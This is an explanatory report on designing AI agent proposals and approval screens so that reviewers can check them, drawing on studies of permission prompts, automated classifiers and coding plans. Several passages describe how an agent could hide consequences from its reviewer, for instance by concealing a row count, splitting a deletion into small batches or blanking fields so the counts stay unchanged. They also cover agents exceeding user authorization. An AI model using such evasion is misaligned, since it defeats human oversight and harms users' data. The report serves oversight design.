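# Designing agent proposals so that reviewers can verify them

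## What a reviewer needs in order to check a proposed action

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal that a user sets. Most current agents are built on a large language model. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define them as systems that combine such a model with other software to call and run external tools. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can use these tools to edit files, query a database, send email or pay an invoice.

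Some of these actions are irreversible. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the founder of the company PocketOS blamed an AI agent for wiping out three months of customer data in nine seconds. An obvious safeguard is to make the agent ask first. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments, and also when the agent behaves unusually. Asking before every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, and people who see many requests tend to approve them by habit.

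A proposal is what an agent submits for approval before it acts, such as a single command, a plan, a code change or a transaction. The reviewer is the person or model that approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. The reviewer always sees some display of the action (a sentence, a form, a preview), so the designer has to decide what the display should contain and consider whether an agent could make it look complete while leaving out what matters.

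### Before the action and after it

A reviewer of a proposed action has only the current state and a prediction to go on, whereas a reviewer of finished work can open the file, run the tests or count the remaining rows. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) instructs a model that writes review checklists for coding actions not to treat a predicted result as an observed fact. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the approved outcome, which fixes in advance what an application will accept, from the observed outcome, which comes from evidence of what the action did. The two can differ even after a sensible approval, for instance because the data changed in the meantime.

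The reviewer of a proposed action can still prevent the harm it would cause, but must be interrupted to do so. *HANSEL* (2026), which deals with checking web agents after they finish, points out that checking during execution keeps users involved for as long as the agent works.

A system can supply some of the missing evidence by running a command before asking for approval. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs each command inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, then shows an approver what happened and restores the earlier state if the approver objects. The approver sees actual effects instead of predicted ones, but only those that stay inside the sandbox. Restoring the earlier state can't unsend an email, so the system cuts off outside network access while the command runs.

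### What a display has to tell apart

Wu and colleagues start with a coding agent that proposes a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one workspace the command deletes only files that the build will regenerate, but in another, where a configuration file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and its history. The command's text is identical in both cases, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

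*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. When no error appears, the user cannot tell whether the installation failed or was never attempted.

Let *D(r)* be the display a reviewer sees when an action would have the result *r*. Suppose *r₁* is acceptable, *r₂* is not, and *D(r₁) = D(r₂)*. A reviewer who relies only on the display will treat the two cases the same way, and so will either approve a harmful action or block an acceptable one. Attention and expertise do not help, because nothing in the display distinguishes the two results.

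A display only needs to preserve the distinctions that separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones. Which results are acceptable depends on the request. Deleting a folder may be what the user asked for in one case and a serious mistake in another, which is a good reason to show the user's original instruction, word for word, next to the proposed action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) makes this a design principle.

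A complete log of everything the agent touched would technically meet the condition, but it would be nearly useless to a reviewer with half a minute. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) includes this limit in its formal model, in which evaluators judge from a partial observation because they may lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent did. IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear and to avoid long logs. This is reasonable, but each cut may remove the detail a reviewer needed to tell two results apart.

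A proposal is checkable when its display lets a reviewer tell acceptable results from unacceptable ones in the time available. The same proposal can therefore be checkable for a database administrator with ten minutes but not for a sales manager with ten seconds. A hidden consequence is an effect that matters to the reviewer but that the reviewer cannot find in the display, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

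### One deletion, shown five ways

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up a database of 41,200 customers. The agent decides to delete the "inactive" ones, using a filter that selects every record whose last login is blank or more than two years old. The filter might match 40 records, all of them abandoned accounts that the company wants deleted. But suppose the agent converted the login dates to a new format an hour earlier, and the conversion failed for another 39,960 customers and left their dates blank. The same filter would then match 40,000 records, and deleting them could put the company out of business.

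An agent proposing an action in free text might write, "I will remove inactive customer records to clean up the database." The reviewer can check that this is a deletion, that it concerns customers and that it is related to the request. But they have to trust the agent about what "inactive" means, whether the deletion is permanent and how many records it will remove.

**Typed fields.** A typed structure is a fixed set of named fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value, in place of free text. The proposal becomes:

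```
action:      delete permanently
database:    production
table:       customers
condition:   last_login before 2024-12-05, or blank
```

Agents already call many tools in roughly this form. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to outside software. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, gives each tool a name and a schema for its inputs, and recommends showing those inputs to the user before the call. The reviewer can now see that the target is the live database, not a test copy, and can question the words "or blank". Software can also reject a form with a missing field.

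The number of rows is still unknown. If the agent fills in an extra field for it, the value could still be wrong, because the type guarantees only that it is a whole number. Tools under this standard can carry tags such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these can also be wrong. In a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, the standard's maintainers warn that an untrusted server can tag a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

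A **stated justification** gives the proposer's reasons, assumptions and evidence for an action. Here the agent adds that the retention policy calls for removing accounts after two years without a login, and that it assumes a blank date means the customer never logged in. The reviewer can look up the policy. The assumption is more useful to check because it is false in the 40,000-row case, and a reviewer who knows that customers must log in to place an order might notice the error. But the agent gives the same justification in both cases, so a reviewer who doesn't check it learns nothing about the row count. The reviewer also has to trust that the stated reasons influenced the agent's choice. IMDA cautions that a model's written chain of thought may not faithfully explain its actions.

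A reviewer needs a baseline to compare a proposed action with, which can be another action or doing nothing. A statement of what would happen under that alternative is called a counterfactual. For example, an agent that proposes deleting database records could report that archiving them instead would cost a few dollars a month and let staff restore any of them, while doing nothing would leave the database slightly slow.

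A comparison of alternatives does not reveal how many records are affected either, but it may be enough for a good decision. If staff can undo archiving and it brings nearly all the benefit of the proposed action, the reviewer can ask for it without knowing whether 40 or 40,000 records are at stake. The reviewer still has to trust the agent's estimates of each option's downsides and its choice of alternatives, since the agent may have left out the best one, such as sending the list to the sales team first.

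An **expected-change diff** lists what an action is predicted to add, alter or remove, relative to a recorded current state. Software other than the agent runs the action's filter as a read-only query and adds the result to the proposal.

| | 40-row case | 40,000-row case |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records now | 41,200 | 41,200 |
| Records to delete | 40 | 40,000 |
| Of these, login date blank | 0 | 39,960 |
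| Orders deleted with them | 65 | 212,000 |
| Customer records left | 41,160 | 1,200 |

The two displays now differ for the first time. The diff also shows that this database deletes a customer's orders along with the customer, an effect not stated in the instruction.

The reviewer still has to take several things on trust. The figures describe the database at the moment of the query, and more rows may match by the time the deletion runs. The software checked only the database, so the figures leave out effects elsewhere, such as a mailing service cancelling subscriptions when a customer record disappears. The total can also be correct even if the deletion includes records that should stay. A reviewer can read 40 names and spot a former client who still owes the company money, but nobody will read 40,000. A large diff therefore needs groups and samples, which again hide differences between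 records. Wu and colleagues partly address this by including a count of omitted events in their reports, so the approver at least knows how much is missing.

### Where the display comes from

The five versions mix material from different sources, and the source often matters more than the format.

The agent provides the summary, the reasons and the comparison in its description of the action. This description may be the only place where the action's purpose appears, and any part of it can be wrong.

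The exact instruction, here the filter and the delete command, is better evidence, as long as the system runs exactly what the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the actual tool, file and recipient, and require a new check if any of these change after the review. But the instruction is the same whether the filter matches 40 rows or 40,000, and many reviewers could not read it. IMDA describes a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent that puts a plain-language explanation beside complex commands. In the sample, the explanation of a database backup includes the assurance that the original will not change. A novice needs that assurance but has to take it on trust, and so is again relying on a description.

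The remaining source is other software, which can predict what an action will do, as the diff does, or log what has already happened. A trusted record is a log of actions and their effects made by software that does not rely on the agent's account. In the 40,000-row case, it would record that the agent's own conversion step had emptied the blank date fields, which the diff does not show.

The consequences of an action often depend on earlier steps. In the leading example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent asks to send a file to an auditor whom the user has approved. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, when the user had allowed only summary totals. Their system has a separate verdict for incomplete records, so that missing evidence is not mistaken for a clean result.

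A check may be only partly independent of the agent. If software counts the rows but the agent chose which copy of the database to query, the count may be wrong because the agent chose the wrong copy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the word "verified" never stand alone, and that a record identify the validator, the source of its evidence, how separate it was from the actor and the rule for when it stopped checking. "40 rows, verified" might mean that the agent counted the rows itself, so a reviewer can check the claim more easily if it reads "40 rows, counted by the production server at 14:05 with the filter above".

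### How a consequence goes missing

The reviewer in the 40,000-row case might read "about 40 records" and approve. The figure could be an error, with the agent having counted the rows in a test copy where the dates were intact and reported that count.

The agent may also have left something out unintentionally. For example, the 212,000 orders may be missing from the proposal because the form has no field for linked records and the agent never looked for any. Every statement in the proposal about the deletion might still be true.

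The agent may instead have had the figure of 40,000 and left it out because the reviewer would have refused, which is deliberate concealment. We can use that word for a model without a theory of machine minds, as long as the model had the information and the prospect of a refusal explains the omission. An agent could also conceal the scale of a deletion without making a false statement, by splitting 40,000 rows into a thousand deletions of 40 rows, each with an accurate diff.

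A reviewer can rarely tell from the display alone which of these happened. A trusted record can help rule out a cause. If it shows that the agent queried the live database, received the answer 40,000 and then wrote 40, the error did not come from counting the wrong copy. The cause matters because each one has a different remedy. If the agent counted the wrong copy, a fresh count on the live database corrects the error. If it left out linked records, a mandatory field for them prevents that omission, but not the omission of effects that the form's designer did not foresee. If the agent is concealing something, giving it more fields to fill in is a weak defence, and the reviewer needs evidence that the agent can neither write nor influence.

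Ruling out steering is the harder part. An agent that knows the diff counts deleted rows could overwrite every name and address with blanks and leave the count unchanged. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem using an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond with plans too complicated for people to follow. People judge each plan by a prediction of what a camera will show, but the picture looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has replaced it with a fake. Christiano and colleagues think adding independent sensors is sensible but do not want to rely on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every sensor. They would prefer to train the model that makes the prediction to report what it knows about events the camera does not show.

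## Permission prompts: approving one action at a time

Agents usually ask for approval through a permission prompt, a message that shows one command or tool call and lets the user allow or refuse it. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents to see how they ask for permission: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Cowork, OpenAI's ChatGPT in chat mode and agent mode, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Four of the five asked the user to approve individual actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and could open Gmail without asking.

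When these products did not ask the user, they tended to have a second language model review the action, and users had little control over the review. Codex users could turn automated review on or off, but only for all tools at once. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval", and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems. Twelve try to spare users the work of writing rules, but none of the twelve has both formally defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement.

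Both companies have been moving towards automated review. OpenAI's documentation lists three approval policies for Codex: asking before any command outside a trusted set, asking only when the agent needs to leave its sandbox, and never asking. Either the user or a reviewing agent can answer the requests. OpenAI reports that sessions with the reviewing agent stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. The reviewer is a separate agent because training pushes the main agent to finish its task, and OpenAI argues that this creates pressure to treat approval requests as obstacles.

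Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode a classifier, which is itself a language model, decides whether to allow or block each action instead of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan. Anthropic justified the change with published data on how people had been answering the prompts.

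### Approval by habit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in a hundred should be refused. Users' settings are better evidence that many no longer wanted to be asked. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

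Developers' own accounts are a little more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

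Some prompts also give even a careful reader very little information about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 incident reports, found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. According to the study, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Users who see many such prompts in a row become more likely to allow everything.

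Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing an automated system wears down the skills that reviewing requires. They draw on an old observation about industrial automation, that an operator who rarely has to intervene is least prepared when intervention matters. If they are right, a better prompt would help less than its designer hopes, because reviewers would be getting worse at reviewing. However, much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation. A loss of skill over months is also different from a loss of attention within an afternoon, and Anthropic measured only the loss of attention.

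### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.)

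Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from the tester as well as the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, which hardly justifies interrupting the testers.

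Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest from the start.

The prompt here showed the danger, so testers could distinguish an acceptable command from an unacceptable one, but most didn't act on that information. Adding more fields would do little to change that and might make it worse by giving people more to skip.

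The 13.6% figure may not reflect how often people catch dangerous commands in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain a decision it had already made. Mistakes had no consequences for the testers because the code was not theirs, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people refuse reliably and others never do, or whether an early scare would have made them more alert.

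The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier test in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* did include harmless commands, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. In the same test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concluded at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

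Evidence from real use is consistent with the tester study but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those working on live systems may well have been more inclined to keep the prompts.

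Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that automated review is better than constant permission prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, in which text hidden in a file or web page redirects the agent.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and also withholds what the tools return. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. A stated justification can therefore make a reviewer less reliable, at least when the reviewer is a model that can't check it.

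But the choice has a drawback when the harm is hidden in a script that the command calls. Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on 102 tasks of this kind. At least 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with each of six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Their own system, which tries out each command in a sandbox, reduced this to 7.8%. It blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the script was harmless.

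An independent test in November 2026 examined actions that are harmful only because the user has not authorised them. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese coding agent Qwen Code on ordinary maintenance tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposes to delete a colleague's. The automated checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions. In this sample, the checkers showed no statistically significant ability to distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

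This does not contradict Anthropic's 89%, because the planted commands were obviously dangerous. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. A human reviewer who had not written the request would have had the same problem. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to a named user and a named project. The checkers' approval rate for these 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

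These are best-case figures because the added sentences came from the same rules Yang and colleagues used to mark actions as out of scope. Real users will forget to mention some of their limits. Still, switching to stronger checking models produced no comparable gain, which suggests the missing information mattered more than the checker's ability.

### Harmless steps, forbidden result

An attentive reviewer who knows the rules can still approve a harmful action if the harm depends on what the agent did earlier. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call this a compositional authorization failure, in which every action passes its own check but the actions together break a rule for the whole task. In one of their tests, an agent went beyond the user's consent in this way in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no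 measurable difference, while one that tracked how the actions combined eliminated the failures.

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger for cases like their example of the auditor's file made from raw invoice rows. It follows four design principles.

The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from the system's record. A statement just above the buttons describes the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor. Each part of the statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen marks any evidence that is missing. The statement does not call the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

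To produce the statement, the software keeps a lineage graph, a map of where each file came from. Links in the graph record that one item derives from another, that the agent copied it somewhere, or that the agent gave someone access to it. Suppose the agent reads the inputs *z₁* to *zₖ* and then writes a new file *z′*. If *L(z)* is the set of everything that *z* descends from, the software makes sure that

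*L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)*

The new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. The agent may not have copied every input into the file, but this rule keeps sensitive sources from being left out of the record. Ancestry alone is not enough to decide the invoice case, because a file of summary totals also descends from the raw rows, so the software must also consider how the agent made the file.

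Before each consequential action, the software compares the predicted effect with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is "unknown" if part of the relevant history is missing. If the history is complete, the verdict is "violation" when the effect would break the policy and "allowed" when it would not.

### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens. Each volunteer judged twelve proposals, six harmful and six acceptable, drawn from email and calendar work, cloud documents and purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve, and the benign approval rate is the share of acceptable ones. Both rates are needed because a reviewer can reach an unsafe approval rate of zero by refusing everything.

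| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe approved | Benign approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the exact tool inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's instruction and every event in order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
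| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Moving from the plain prompt to the full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and the ledger cut them by another 8.3 points. Participants correctly answered 57.1% of questions about the situation with the plain prompt, 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the ledger. But the log and the ledger each took at least twice as long as the plain prompt, and participants rated them as much more demanding.

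The ledger's advantage over the log is the most interesting result for a designer, because it would mean that arrangement alone helps, but it is also the least certain. The gap is only ten decisions, 39 approvals against 29. Even if every decision were independent, chance could easily shift such a gap by 11 points in either direction. The decisions are not independent, because a trusting participant will tend to approve several harmful proposals and some scenarios are harder than others.

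Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for both and estimated a reduction of 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true difference with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger probably helps, but the data are also consistent with no effect or slight harm. By a standard formula, an experiment would need about 455 harmful proposals per screen, nearly four times as many as this one, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. Accounting for repeated decisions by the same people would raise this number.

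For violations that depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each screen. The ledger gave no advantage here, although Hossain and colleagues designed it to make such links visible. They suggest that a single sentence may be too compressed when data passes through several files on its way out, and that reviewers may need a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. That is plausible, but 30 decisions is very few. The ledger did about as well on these cases as it did overall, while the log did better than its average, so the tie may partly be luck.

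Hossain and colleagues also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. If one were wrong, the reviewer might be worse off than with a raw log, because a clear sentence is easier to believe. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice deliberately false or incomplete summaries, and say this should come next.

A separate test measured how often the software finds violations. It raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for the other 6. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 without the links between files. These results require a complete and trustworthy record. When parts of the record were missing, the software caught only 51 of the 80, and agents finished only 76.7% of their legitimate tasks if every "unknown" was blocked.

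### When unsafe proposals are rare

Half of the proposals in the ledger study were harmful. The share is presumably far smaller in ordinary use, so the same rates would have different implications there.

If 100 of 10,000 proposals are unsafe, reviewers using the plain prompt would approve 55 of the unsafe ones (55.0%) and refuse 825 of the 9,900 acceptable ones (8.3%). With the ledger, they would approve about 24 unsafe proposals and refuse about 1,400 acceptable ones (14.2%). The ledger would therefore prevent about 31 harmful actions but add nearly 580 refusals of legitimate work, or roughly 19 for each harmful action prevented. That trade is well worth making if the harm is as serious as deleting a customer database, but not if the worst outcome is a badly named file.

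Which prompt gives higher overall accuracy depends on how many proposals are unsafe. In the study, people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the ledger and 68.3% with the plain prompt. If only one proposal in a hundred were unsafe and people approved safe and unsafe proposals at the same rates as in the study, accuracy would be 85.7% with the ledger and 91.2% with the plain prompt. The plain prompt is more accurate whenever fewer than about 16% of proposals are unsafe, because its users refuse less often. This is more a reason to distrust accuracy as a measure than to prefer the plain prompt, since an approver that accepts everything would be 99% accurate when one proposal in a hundred is unsafe.

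The calculation assumes that reviewers keep the same two rates when harmful proposals become rare, which they almost certainly would not. Someone who has seen fifty harmless requests in a row expects the next one to be harmless too. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the effect. If reviewers caught unsafe proposals as rarely as its testers did, they would approve about 86 of the 100 harmful proposals. If they refused acceptable proposals at the 3% rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts, they would turn down about 300 acceptable ones. They would therefore approve more harmful proposals and refuse fewer acceptable ones than reviewers using the plain prompt in the ledger study. It is unclear how much of the ledger's benefit would remain if reviewers using it also became more inclined to approve.

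The calculation also treats a refusal as final and all mistakes of the same kind as equally serious. In practice, an agent often finds another way after a refusal, so a wrongful refusal may delay the work by only a minute. But a persistent agent may also get a second chance to take a harmful action.

If the ledger software screened the same 10,000 proposals at its own error rates, and everything it marked as a violation or unknown were blocked, it would let through about 6 unsafe proposals and stop about 580 acceptable ones. Both figures are lower than those for people reading the ledger. The comparison favors the software, because its test cases were scripted and its record was complete. Even so, the result supports Hossain and colleagues' suggestion that software should decide the clear cases and refer the unknown ones to a person, with the missing evidence stated.

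### How much to approve at once

The two studies point to different weaknesses of approving one action at a time. Anthropic's testers could see the evidence but had seen too many prompts to use it. With the plain prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judged only twelve proposals but lacked the history that made some of them harmful. Asking less often would help with the first weakness, and showing each action with its history would help with the second.

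Both changes favour a larger unit of approval, one that covers a decision the user would recognise as their own, such as sending a particular file, made from particular data, to a particular person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that several tool calls may carry out one such decision, and that further calls need no new approval while they stay within its scope. The reviewer would then see one request instead of the current ten, and might be more likely to read it.

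Claude Code users' greater willingness to reject plans is weak evidence for this idea. A user can reject a plan without noticing any danger, simply because they prefer a different design, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans to test whether users would notice them. A plan also comes before many details exist. Someone who approves "delete inactive customers" as part of a plan has not yet seen that the filter matches 40,000 records. Approving larger units therefore depends on a clear statement of scope and on software that stops the agent and asks again when an action falls outside it.

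*When Should Users Check?* (Salerno et al., 2025) compared confirmation at intermediate points of a task with a single confirmation at the end. The 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, but this does not mean that they catch more errors that way.

Users can also decide on more than one action at a time by setting rules for whole categories in advance. This worked badly in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven, while people who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked only about 40%.

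Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules were not too permissive. But this left most decisions to the prompts, and participants approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were sensible. For example, most participants in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as excessive because nobody had requested it. Still, the experiment shows that a standing rule saves attention only if the user is willing to choose "always" or "never".

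Neither Anthropic nor Hossain and colleagues varied the unit of approval. A direct test would give two groups the same workflow with the same hidden violation, and ask one group to approve every call and the other to approve the decision as a whole. It would also need to run long enough for people to get bored, with violations as rare as they are in real work. Until someone runs such a test, the case for larger units of approval is an inference from two different kinds of failure.

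A reviewer who sees only one task at a time will miss some violations, however large each task is. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the same slots are free in two cases, but the assistant offers Tuesday afternoon when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday morning when it is a confidential job interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them lets someone who knows the pattern work out why the user is busy.

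Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect any of these violations if it examines each run separately and never raises a false alarm. The rule requires any two runs with the same task and the same free slots to disclose the same thing. A single run cannot break this rule on its own, so a monitor that flags one has raised a false alarm. Nine language models acting as reviewers approved almost every action when they saw them one at a time, but objected when they saw both runs together. To catch such a leak, a system must either compare the agent's actions across runs or block some offers that reveal nothing.

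## Coding plans that list assumptions, decisions and tests

Several coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, have a plan mode in which the user approves a whole task before work begins. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can also ask for changes or rewrite the plan in a text editor. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for unclear requirements and far-reaching changes, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

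In Claude Code, approving a plan also determines how the agent's later actions are reviewed. The first option on the approval prompt accepts the plan and switches the session to auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The second accepts the plan but lets the user review each edit. Someone who picks the first option therefore decides both that the plan is good and that they don't need to see the individual steps. If the user started the session with permission checks disabled, the plan may be the last thing they see before the work is finished.

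### How developers read plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but interviews suggest that many developers read them quickly. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use plans. Six skimmed them, limited their reading time or passed through the review with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line.

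Another developer did the reverse and barely looked at the finished code after reading the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Felder and colleagues note that some of these developers also treated the plan as a stand-in for the work. Either habit can be sensible for one person, but if a team's plan reviewer relies on the code review and its code reviewer relies on the plan review, nobody may check either properly.

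Careful reading would not have caught every problem, because a plan that misses a restriction looks as complete as a plan for a project that has none. One interviewee described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The agent had overlooked the restriction, which another team had documented deep in its own wiki.

The interviewees also had trouble giving feedback because the plans arrived as long chat messages. One plan had several numbered lists that each started at 1, so "change item 3" was ambiguous. Some interviewees doubted that approving a plan guaranteed much about the code. One had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

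### What a Waypoint plan contains

In response, Felder and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built Waypoint, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that works with existing agents. The agent writes its plan as a file in the project, following instructions that specify the sections and what goes in each.

The plan opens with the expected result and a list of what it excludes. The agent then states which code, documents and outside systems it inspected and which it could not reach. In the network case, the developer would have known where to look if the plan had stated that the agent had not read other teams' documentation. Software, rather than the agent, could compile the list of opened files from the session log. That would make the list a trusted record, but it could not include sources the agent never thought of.

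The agent then lists its assumptions and labels each one by its evidence. If it has seen the evidence in the project's code, it names the file and the relevant piece of code. Otherwise, it labels the assumption as based on a named outside source, to be tested during the work, or merely asserted. For these three kinds, the agent must also either link the assumption to a test or state what goes wrong if it is false.

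For each important design decision, the agent gives the chosen approach, the reason for it and the alternatives it rejected. It can also flag a decision that departs from the request or affects security. The rejected alternatives show the reviewer which other designs were available, but the format does not require the agent to predict what would happen under each one or if the code were left unchanged.

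Each phase of the plan ends with acceptance criteria, which are yes-or-no conditions that the finished work must meet. Where possible, the agent names a command or test that checks each criterion and states the expected result. A person judges the rest, such as whether a layout looks right, and the agent may not mark those criteria as met.

Before showing the plan, the agent rereads it to find assumptions it used but did not state. This may catch accidental omissions, but not deliberate ones. The agent then collapses the details that only the implementing agent needs.

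A reviewer can comment on any passage, edit the text, add or remove criteria, and reject an assumption or decision. Whatever the reviewer does not reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because people would click through a long series of confirmations without reading them. But the rule also means that a reviewer may accept an assumption without reading it.

### An assumption and a criterion, written badly and well

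Suppose an agent is adding a Trash folder to a bookmark manager, so that deleting a bookmark only hides it and the user can restore it later. A poor plan might include these two lines:

```
Assumption:  Search will handle deleted bookmarks correctly.
Criterion:   Trash works as expected and is well tested.
```

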